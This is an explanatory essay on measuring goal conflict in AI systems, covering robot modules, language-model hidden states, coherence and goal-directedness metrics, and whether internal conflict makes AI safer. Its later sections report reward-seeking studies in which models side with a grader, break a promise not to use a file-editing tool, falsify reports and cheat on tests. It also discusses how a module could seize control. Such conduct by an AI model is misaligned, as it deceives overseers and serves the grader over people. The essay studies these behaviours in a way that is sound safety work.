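Variance alone is poor evidence of goal conflict. The transformers that imitated an optimizer had only one objective, yet variance made up most of the larger ones' error. A language model may also give different answers because it hasn't learned the fact or because of a misleading worked example, and neither cause requires a second goal.

Goals can also conflict without producing any variance. The robot at the kerb may give up time for safety in the same way on every trip. An agent might even undermine itself by writing a piece of code and then deleting it in every run. One of the study's researchers acknowledged that they hadn't examined whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. A commenter on the critique gives a human example closer to goal conflict, in which someone keeps making a commitment and then abandoning it.

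To find out whether variance comes from conflict, researchers could score every attempt on each goal separately. If a delivery robot has more near misses on its faster runs, speed and safety are trading off. If a dirty camera is causing the variance, the bad runs should tend to be both slower and less safe. A robot that is indifferent between a fast route and a safe one would also show the first pattern, so researchers would then need to change the stakes, for instance by adding pedestrians, and see whether the robot's choices shift towards safety. Hägele and colleagues compared each attempt only with the intended result, so they could measure inconsistency but not trace it to competing goals.

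## Can goal conflict be detected inside the system?

Behavioural tests can miss a conflict that the arbitrator always settles the same way, but an engineer who can see each module's recommendation would notice it at once. Most neural networks have no labelled modules, so researchers must first find something inside the network to compare.

### Counting disagreements between modules

Many robots combine a local policy, which reacts to the latest sensor readings, with a global planner, which works out the whole route. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, proposes three signs of lasting disagreement between them:

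- **Mismatch rate:** the share of recent decisions on which the two modules recommend different next steps.
- **Persistence:** the number of decisions in a row on which they disagree.
- **Rationale gap:** how far their reasons differ, for instance because the planner expects much more risk, or because risk dominates one module's costs and energy dominates the other's.

Suppose the modules in each of two delivery robots disagree on eight of 20 decisions. In one robot, they never disagree twice in a row. In the other, all eight disagreements are consecutive and occur as the robot approaches a towpath. Both robots have a mismatch rate of 40%, but only the run of eight suggests a standing disagreement about the towpath. Isolated mismatches could come from sensor noise or from routes that are almost equally good.

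Counting mismatches also leaves out how much is at stake. The gap described earlier, between the sum of the modules' highest scores and the best total for any single action, does reflect the stakes, provided that the modules use the same units. Suppose the local policy gives the towpath 10 and the road 9, while the planner gives them 4 and 9. This counts as one mismatch, and the gap is 19 − 18 = 1. If the local policy's scores were 10 and 9.9 and the planner's were 8.9 and 9, there would still be one mismatch, but the gap would be only 0.1.

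Howard calls this kind of disagreement "belief incoherence", a useful reminder that it may not come from conflicting goals. Both modules may have the goal of reaching the same door and disagree only because the planner's map is out of date. An engineer could give them the same map and see whether the mismatches stop. If the mismatches continue, the modules probably differ in how far ahead they look or in how they weigh risk against time.

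Howard suggests another check for a robot that keeps switching between a short, risky route and a long, safe one. The engineer records whether the switches follow changes on the map or changes in the robot's internal weights on risk, time and energy. Switches that follow changes in the weights are better evidence of competing goals.

These proposals have had little testing. Howard gives no general values for the thresholds and reports no mismatch rates. In the one simulation, an agent searches a 10 × 10 grid for food, some of it poisonous, and remembers where it had bad experiences. In one case it took 12 moves to reach food it could have reached in 10. Howard interprets this mainly as belief incoherence, but the logged comparison is between the chosen route and one calculated without the bad memories. It measures how much the memories affected the choice, not how often two modules disagreed.

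Howard would resolve disagreements by averaging the modules' costs, giving the planner more weight near hazards, letting it veto dangerous steps, and committing the robot to each decision for several steps. The mismatch rate would be an unreliable sign of success, because averaging the costs changes what the robot does without changing what either module recommends. The rate could stay at 40% even if the robot stopped switching back and forth between actions, or it could fall simply because the robot now avoided the places where its modules disagree.

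### Two answers in one language model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured conflict between two possible answers to a question. For example, they told a model that the capital of France is New York and then asked it what the capital is. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody contradicted it.

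As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. To find out what a hidden state encodes, the researchers copied it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted the hidden state as encoding Paris. They measured an answer's strength at a given point in the text as the share of layers from which they could recover it this way. They call these encoded answers "beliefs", whether or not the model treats them as true.

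If the two answers have strengths φ₁ and φ₂, the conflict score at that point is

c = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|).

The product is large only if both answers are strong, and the last factor shrinks as their strengths move apart.

| Strength of "Paris" | Strength of "New York" | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 |

The score for a whole response is the average of the scores at each point, so it misses conflict that alternates from one point to the next. If a model encoded only Paris at one word and only New York at the next, and kept switching, every score would be zero.

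The researchers compared the third of responses with the most conflict to the third with the least. Each prompt told the model to settle conflicts by trusting either the user or its own knowledge. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's false answer.

| Model | Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |
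| Qwen3 4B | Trust the user | 28% | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B | Trust your own knowledge | 35% | 30% |

When there was more conflict, both models more closely followed whichever instruction they were given. The researchers also studied Gemma 3 27B but left it out of this comparison because it always adopted the user's answer when told to trust the user.

The pattern might mean that the models detect the conflict and look for a rule to settle it. Alternatively, processing the whole prompt more thoroughly may lead a model both to encode the two answers and to follow the instruction. To test for a causal effect, the researchers took responses in which Llama had given the true answer and added hidden states encoding both answers, without changing the written reasoning. Llama switched to the false answer in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user, and in 1.4% when it favoured the model's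 own knowledge.

This supports the idea that conflict makes the model rely on the instruction, but a simpler explanation also fits. A model told to trust the user may already be close to switching, so almost any disturbance would make it switch more often. Adding an unrelated concept under both instructions would show how much of the difference this explains.

The read-out used the difference in strength between the two answers to predict the final answer, and was right 90% of the time, compared with about 73% for counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning. When a model resisted the false claim, it still strongly encoded the false answer during its reasoning in 64% of cases. A test of outputs alone would have missed this, because the output scores showed no trace of the false answer by the time the model answered.

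Conflict between answers is different from conflict between goals, because a model choosing between Paris and New York may have only one goal, to answer correctly. Adapting the score to goals would be difficult. A model that carefully balances speed against safety should encode both strongly, so it would score high even when working as intended. Related concepts are also hard to separate. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left out a second task, about what a pronoun refers to, because the candidates were often linked, like "iPod" and "Apple", and the score would have reflected that link instead of a conflict. Related goals, such as honesty and helpfulness, could cause the same problem.

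### Predictions before and after an update

A model's current predictions may also conflict with the predictions it expects to make after learning more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. The method doesn't require access to the model's hidden states, but researchers must be able to update the model repeatedly on imagined data.

Suppose a robot assigns a 70% probability to a street being clear. It is about to get a sensor reading, and it assigns equal probability to a good reading and a bad one. A good reading would raise its estimate to 90%, and a bad one would lower it to 30%. Its expected future estimate is therefore 60%, which doesn't match its current 70%. If a bad reading lowered the estimate only to 50%, the average would be 70% and the robot would be coherent.

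The *incoherence ratio* is

Ψ = (gap between current and expected future prediction)² / (average squared spread of the future predictions).

Here the gap is 0.1 and each future prediction lies 0.3 from their average, so Ψ = 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. Dividing by the spread accounts for some models changing their predictions more than others. An opponent could exploit the gap by offering bets that each seem fair to the robot when it accepts them but together guarantee it a loss. Under the researchers' betting rules, a gap of 0.1 lets the opponent take up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the robot's starting money.

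A positive ratio shows that incoherence could distort a system's decisions, but not that it changes any of them. Suppose the robot can scout one of two streets and scores them 10 and 7 for how much it expects to learn. If incoherence shifts each score by at most 1, the robot still picks the first street. If the scores were 10 and 9.5, it might pick the second. If incoherence shifts both scores by the same amount, the choice doesn't change, however large the shift. Reason and colleagues call a system *action coherent* if replacing its current prediction with its expected future prediction leaves the choice unchanged.

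In one test, eight approximate models had to choose which data to collect. Two formulas for making this choice always agree if the model is coherent. For these models, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. The models at the two ends of that range had about the same incoherence ratio, yet a disagreement did almost nine times as much harm to one as to the other. The harm depended mainly on how accurate the model was. The ratio also varies with the problem, from 0.008 to 0.12 for one method across datasets, so it can rank models only on the same problem.

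A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can have incoherent predictions, so incoherence doesn't require more than one goal. The robot described earlier, which keeps postponing its brake service, could pass this test. If it correctly predicts that it will postpone the service again tomorrow, its predictions are coherent, even though its priorities still change overnight.

### Being directed at a goal

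Another group of measures asks how strongly a system pursues a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better its behaviour can be predicted from a utility function than by chance. They consider agents of every level of skill at pursuing that function, use the one that predicts the behaviour best, and calculate

score = average ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions).

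Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each move a probability of 0.5 yields ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Unlike the conflict scores in the delivery-robot table, these scores don't depend on the units of the goal.

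If the system's goal is unknown, the method searches a range of utility functions and keeps the highest score. This is why being directed at some goal differs from having goals that agree. The table gives that score for four hypothetical robots at a kerb, each choosing whether to cross or wait.

| Robot | Do its goals conflict? | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and safety goals, with safety always winning | Yes | Always waits | 0.69 |
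| Speed and safety goals, with a coin toss deciding | Yes | Waits half the time | 0 |
| Safety goal only | No | Always waits | 0.69 |
| One goal that both actions serve equally well | No | Waits half the time | 0 |

The score depends on whether one utility function fits the behaviour. A conflict doesn't lower the score if the robot always settles it the same way. Indifference lowers the score as much as a coin toss between rival goals does.

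Scoring each goal separately doesn't solve the problem. A robot that always waits scores 0.69 for both safety and speed, because the measure gives the same score to a system that always does the worst thing for a goal as to one that always does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version in which the score is negative when a system acts against a goal. The robot would then score +0.69 for safety and −0.69 for speed, which correctly shows that waiting helps one goal and hurts the other. But a robot that never had a speed goal would get the same scores.

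They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. For example, if a robot's choices affect deliveries only by determining how full its battery is, it will score at least as high for charging as for delivering. The score therefore can't distinguish a useful subgoal from one that has become an end in itself. Researchers could distinguish them with the test described earlier, in which they withdraw the original goal.

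The choice of what to measure also matters a great deal. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions as goals, so measuring whether a chatbot pursues its own text as a goal reveals very little.

### Objections to looking outside and inside

Rajcic and Søgaard developed their case against objective measurement partly in response to this method. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial answer to the example of the maze without cheese. Their measure gives zero to any goal that a system can't influence, so a wandering mouse doesn't count as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a maze, so a mouse desperate for cheese scores the same as one that dislikes it. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there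 is none, which seems right.

If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Subagents with separate rewards face a similar difficulty.

A detector of internal states trained on one system, or on one part of a system, may fail on another, because the two may pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might seek anything yellow and reliably find cheese without representing cheese at all.

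To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence against internal measures in general, because those measures usually examine a network's activations, the numbers it produces while working on a particular input. The weights of two networks may look unrelated even when their activations carry similar information.

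The two philosophers accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

### Reading a map and chasing a key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares to a goal square, with the whole grid in view. They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations.

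The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It often blurred the positions of the agent and the goal, but on average placed them within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the probe reconstructed. This suggests that many mistakes happened because the agent represented the grid inaccurately, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. Behaviour alone couldn't distinguish between these two causes.

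The figure needs some caution because a random wrong move would sometimes fit the reconstructed grid too. The agent's moves also usually fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probe imperfectly captures whatever the model was using. After the model had reasoned about its move, the share of squares a probe recovered fell from 75% to 60%, but another probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. A measure of internal conflict could likewise produce different results before and after reasoning.

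The most direct hint of conflicting goals was that the agent sometimes picked up a key it did not need. When it needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one with a key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with an association learned in training, since keys usually help players progress in games.

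That is plausible, but they didn't look inside the model for a goal of getting the key. The agent may have mistakenly believed it needed the key, which would not be a second goal. The harm was also small. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a key on one path and 75.5% of runs without one, a difference that chance could easily produce in about 100 pairs of runs.

A better test would follow the definition of goal conflict. Researchers could strengthen the model's internal representation of the key, leave the prompt unchanged, and record whether the agent reaches the goal less often. Strengthening the representation of an irrelevant object by the same amount would show how much of the loss came from disturbing the model at all. The method that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used to strengthen answers might be adapted for this, but that may be difficult. When Arghal and colleagues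 edited the agent's activations to change its moves, editing a single layer had no effect, and only editing every layer at once worked. Such a broad edit might damage the model's map of the grid as well as its goals.

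## Is an AI with less internal conflict safer?

Even a perfect measure of goal conflict wouldn't show whether reducing conflict makes a system safer. Conflict makes a system worse at achieving its goals, which is a drawback only if people want it to achieve them. The delivery robot illustrates the four possible cases:

| Goals | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Delivers on time and gives pedestrians plenty of room | Dithers at kerbs, wastes charge and delivers late |
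| Bad | Delivers on time by speeding through crowds | Tries to speed through crowds but keeps turning back to charge |

When the goals are good, less conflict is an improvement. When they are bad, it makes the robot better at doing harm.

A conflicted robot can also cause accidents that serve none of its goals, for example by changing its mind halfway across a road. Let g be the value to people if the system fully achieves its goals, which is negative for bad goals. Let c be the share of those achievements that conflict prevents, and a the damage from erratic behaviour when c is 1. The overall value is then

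g(1 − c) − ac.

Removing all conflict, which lowers c from 1 to 0, changes the outcome from −a, the harm from accidents, to g, the value of what the AI does when it pursues its goals effectively. The gain is g + a. Removing conflict therefore helps if the goals are good, or if they are bad but would do less harm than the accidents. If the goals would do more harm than the accidents, conflict protects people.

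A developer who doesn't know whether a system's goals are good has to weigh both possibilities. Suppose achieving good goals is worth 10, achieving bad ones is worth −100, and a is 5. If p is the probability that the goals are good, removing conflict has an expected gain of 10p − 100(1 − p) + 5, which is positive only if p is above about 86%. The figures are invented, but they show how two people could disagree about reducing conflict only because one trusts the system's goals more.

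Many systems will have both good and bad goals, so the benefit of removing a conflict depends on which goal prevails.

### Competing goals as checks and balances

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), the psychologist Mark Muraven argues for keeping some conflict. He proposes modelling AI systems on human self-regulation, which is how people manage their many goals. The system would have several independent top-level goals competing for control. It would pursue one at a time and suppress the rest, choosing partly by how valuable each goal is and how likely the system is to achieve it. Habit, cues in the surroundings and how near the outcome is would also affect the choice.

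The system would look for another goal after achieving the current one, after making too little progress, or when something more important came up. It would also become fatigued. The longer it suppressed its other goals, the weaker the suppression would become, so it would eventually switch even if all was going well. Muraven argues that without fatigue, a system may pursue a goal to excess. The agent described earlier, which kept bumping into the wall between three fruits indefinitely, would eventually have stopped if it had been subject to fatigue. But fatigue might also make a robot stop crossing a road before it reached the other side.

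Muraven expects a badly specified goal to do less damage when it is one of many. How much less depends on the arbitrator. If the system pursues one goal at a time, a bad goal pursued a fifth of the time wastes less battery charge than one pursued all the time, but a single reckless crossing can still kill someone.

Adding up the goals' scores provides a stronger check. Suppose a dangerous shortcut scores 10 on a robot's flawed speed goal and −3 on each of its four other goals. The total is −2, so the robot stays on the road, though changing the units of one goal's scores could reverse that. The check also fails if all five goals rely on the same false assumption, such as that the shortcut is always empty.

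Muraven admits that such systems would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and perhaps less efficient. They would also be hard to verify, since each might need its own tests. His proposal draws on research about people, and he doesn't report building or testing an artificial version.

Two of the advantages he lists are doubtful. He expects the system to be aligned with people because its goals would start out as human ones, but the human motives in his paper include dominance and increasing one's resources. He also counts the goals' resistance to change as a strength, and predicts that altering or removing one after training would probably cause "catastrophic failure". A developer who discovered a harmful goal would then be unable to fix it.

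His design allows some goals to override all the others, which would settle certain conflicts in advance. He warns against training such goals too strongly, because a robot that must never hurt anyone might be unable to give an injection.

Competing goals restrain each other only if the right one takes priority when it matters. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues that when people keep copying the agents that do best in an environment, the surviving agents settle conflicts between their objectives in whatever way that environment rewards. For example, if a company keeps copying whichever robots make the most deliveries, the robots may keep their safety goal but always put speed first. The argument rests on a mathematical model of an idealized learner and on experiments with small neural networks, which don't establish whether language models work the same way.

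### Is a divided AI less dangerous?

Some people find internal conflict reassuring even when nobody has designed it. They argue that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, has parts that pull in different directions, so an AI is unlikely to devote itself to one disastrous goal. *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, an appendix to the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, notes that conflict between goals may keep an AI system from behaving as a unified agent. The finding that models' errors become less consistent over long tasks also gives this view some support.

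A system can be dangerous without being fully unified. Armies have conquered countries while their generals quarrelled. People put things off and contradict themselves, and companies have feuding departments, yet both often act as if they had a single goal.

AI systems could also be more unified than people. Some human inconsistency probably comes from social pressure. Someone whose neighbours punish a certain trait may learn to hide it while still wanting to express it. A system trained for one goal would not face this pressure, though a chatbot trained to give everyone an acceptable answer might. Developers could also try to build a more unified system, and only one of them would have to succeed for one to exist. If 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 88%.

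A divided system may not stay divided. Its parts could unite in the way suggested by Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts, or one part could take over. Suppose a robot has a scheduler that decides which module is in control. If the modules can't influence the scheduler, a module that keeps searching for the perfect route may stay in control long after the others could have detected that it was wasting time. If they can influence it, each module has a reason to take control of it and keep the others out.

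A part can also gain control by getting more practice. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early in training can determine what it learns. If the speed module controlled the robot for most of the first week, it could learn more than the safety module, perform better and so get even more control.

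Conflict also makes harmful behaviour harder to find by testing. A robot that behaved dangerously on every trip would fail on its first test trip. If a dangerous goal controlled the robot on only one trip in a thousand, a test of 500 trips would miss the problem about 61% of the time, but a fleet of these robots would make about 100 dangerous trips in every 100,000.

### When training unites a model around its grader

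Training may also unite a model's behaviour around a goal its developers didn't intend. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model might learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards, a single strategy that works in almost every training task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

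Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore taught models that the grader and other people wanted different things. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure was

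grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the place of users. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might realize it was being tested.

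In earlier trials, changing a model's beliefs about only one party hadn't worked. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other rules out this kind of inference.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

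They then tested four checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 new models, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

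Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

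The late checkpoint was also more consistent. If all runs in a condition had the same chance of breaking the promise, two runs of the early checkpoint would differ 48% of the time in the first condition and 36% in the second, compared with 23% and 16% for the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint would therefore have scored better on a test of consistency alone, even though its honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

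The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to promises. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The difference between the two sets' effects was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

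These results don't show that the late checkpoint had only one goal. In one run that the researchers chose as an example, it recalled that the leadership considered broken promises unacceptable, then worked out that the grader would fail an honest refusal, and broke its promise. Training may have settled the conflict in the grader's favour without removing it. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal. In the second case, the model might behave quite differently once the grader no longer had power over it.

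Højmark and colleagues found a larger grader gap in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap was 86 points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

The evidence for a general trend is more limited. The o3 results come from one training run, and most of them from coding tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small and uncertain. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study with the open model Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after RLVR (reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers), but didn't find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on the amount or kind of training, and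 one failed replication can't show which.

### Why reward-seeking could spread

A trait can spread during training even if no reward targets it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness.

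This equation resembles Lu and Jiang's covariance law, but it applies to any trait of a model's answers. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about its grader, and 80% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. Each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts. Dividing the covariance (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027) by the average success rate (0.53) shows that the share of attempts with this reasoning rises by about 5 percentage points in the first round. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 92% after ten rounds. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

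Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers report that the framework worked across different training pipelines and models. Knowing which pressures spread misaligned traits would let developers address the cause of those traits.

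Variety in training tasks may be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, possibly because tricks that work in only one environment are reinforced less often. If 1,000 training updates all use one environment, they could reinforce a trick specific to that environment 1,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, they could reinforce each such trick at most ten times, but they could still reinforce reward-seeking 1,000 times.

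In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor. Developers would normally add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, so a remedy for many small conflicting habits could encourage a single unwanted goal. That goal might not be strict reward-seeking, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

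### Which conflicts to reduce and which to keep

Muraven would keep conflicts between a system's basic motives, such as exploring and staying safe, because they stop the system from taking either one too far. But he warns that a system can also make progress on one goal, undo it while pursuing another, and treat this waste of resources as balance. He would have the system's control processes prevent this.

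Critics of relying on disunity could accept much of this. They object to relying on conflicts that nobody designed and whose outcome nobody can predict. They have no reason to keep a robot visiting a depot it no longer needs, or to let its modules conflict because one has an old map. They also don't have to object to a safety goal that often slows deliveries. They would reduce conflicts over which module is in control and make the priority of safety explicit enough to test. Muraven's fatigue process would be hard to reconcile with this approach, since it deliberately lets control shift over time.

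Both sides have reason to keep the conflict in the promise test. A model that values honesty should hesitate when it believes the grader will reward a broken promise. Reinforcement learning with such a grader would tend to gradually remove that hesitation, and the model would score higher and behave more consistently. Developers can counter this by correcting the grader so it stops rewarding broken promises. They can also follow Højmark and colleagues' recommendation to test checkpoints for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting until the model is in use.
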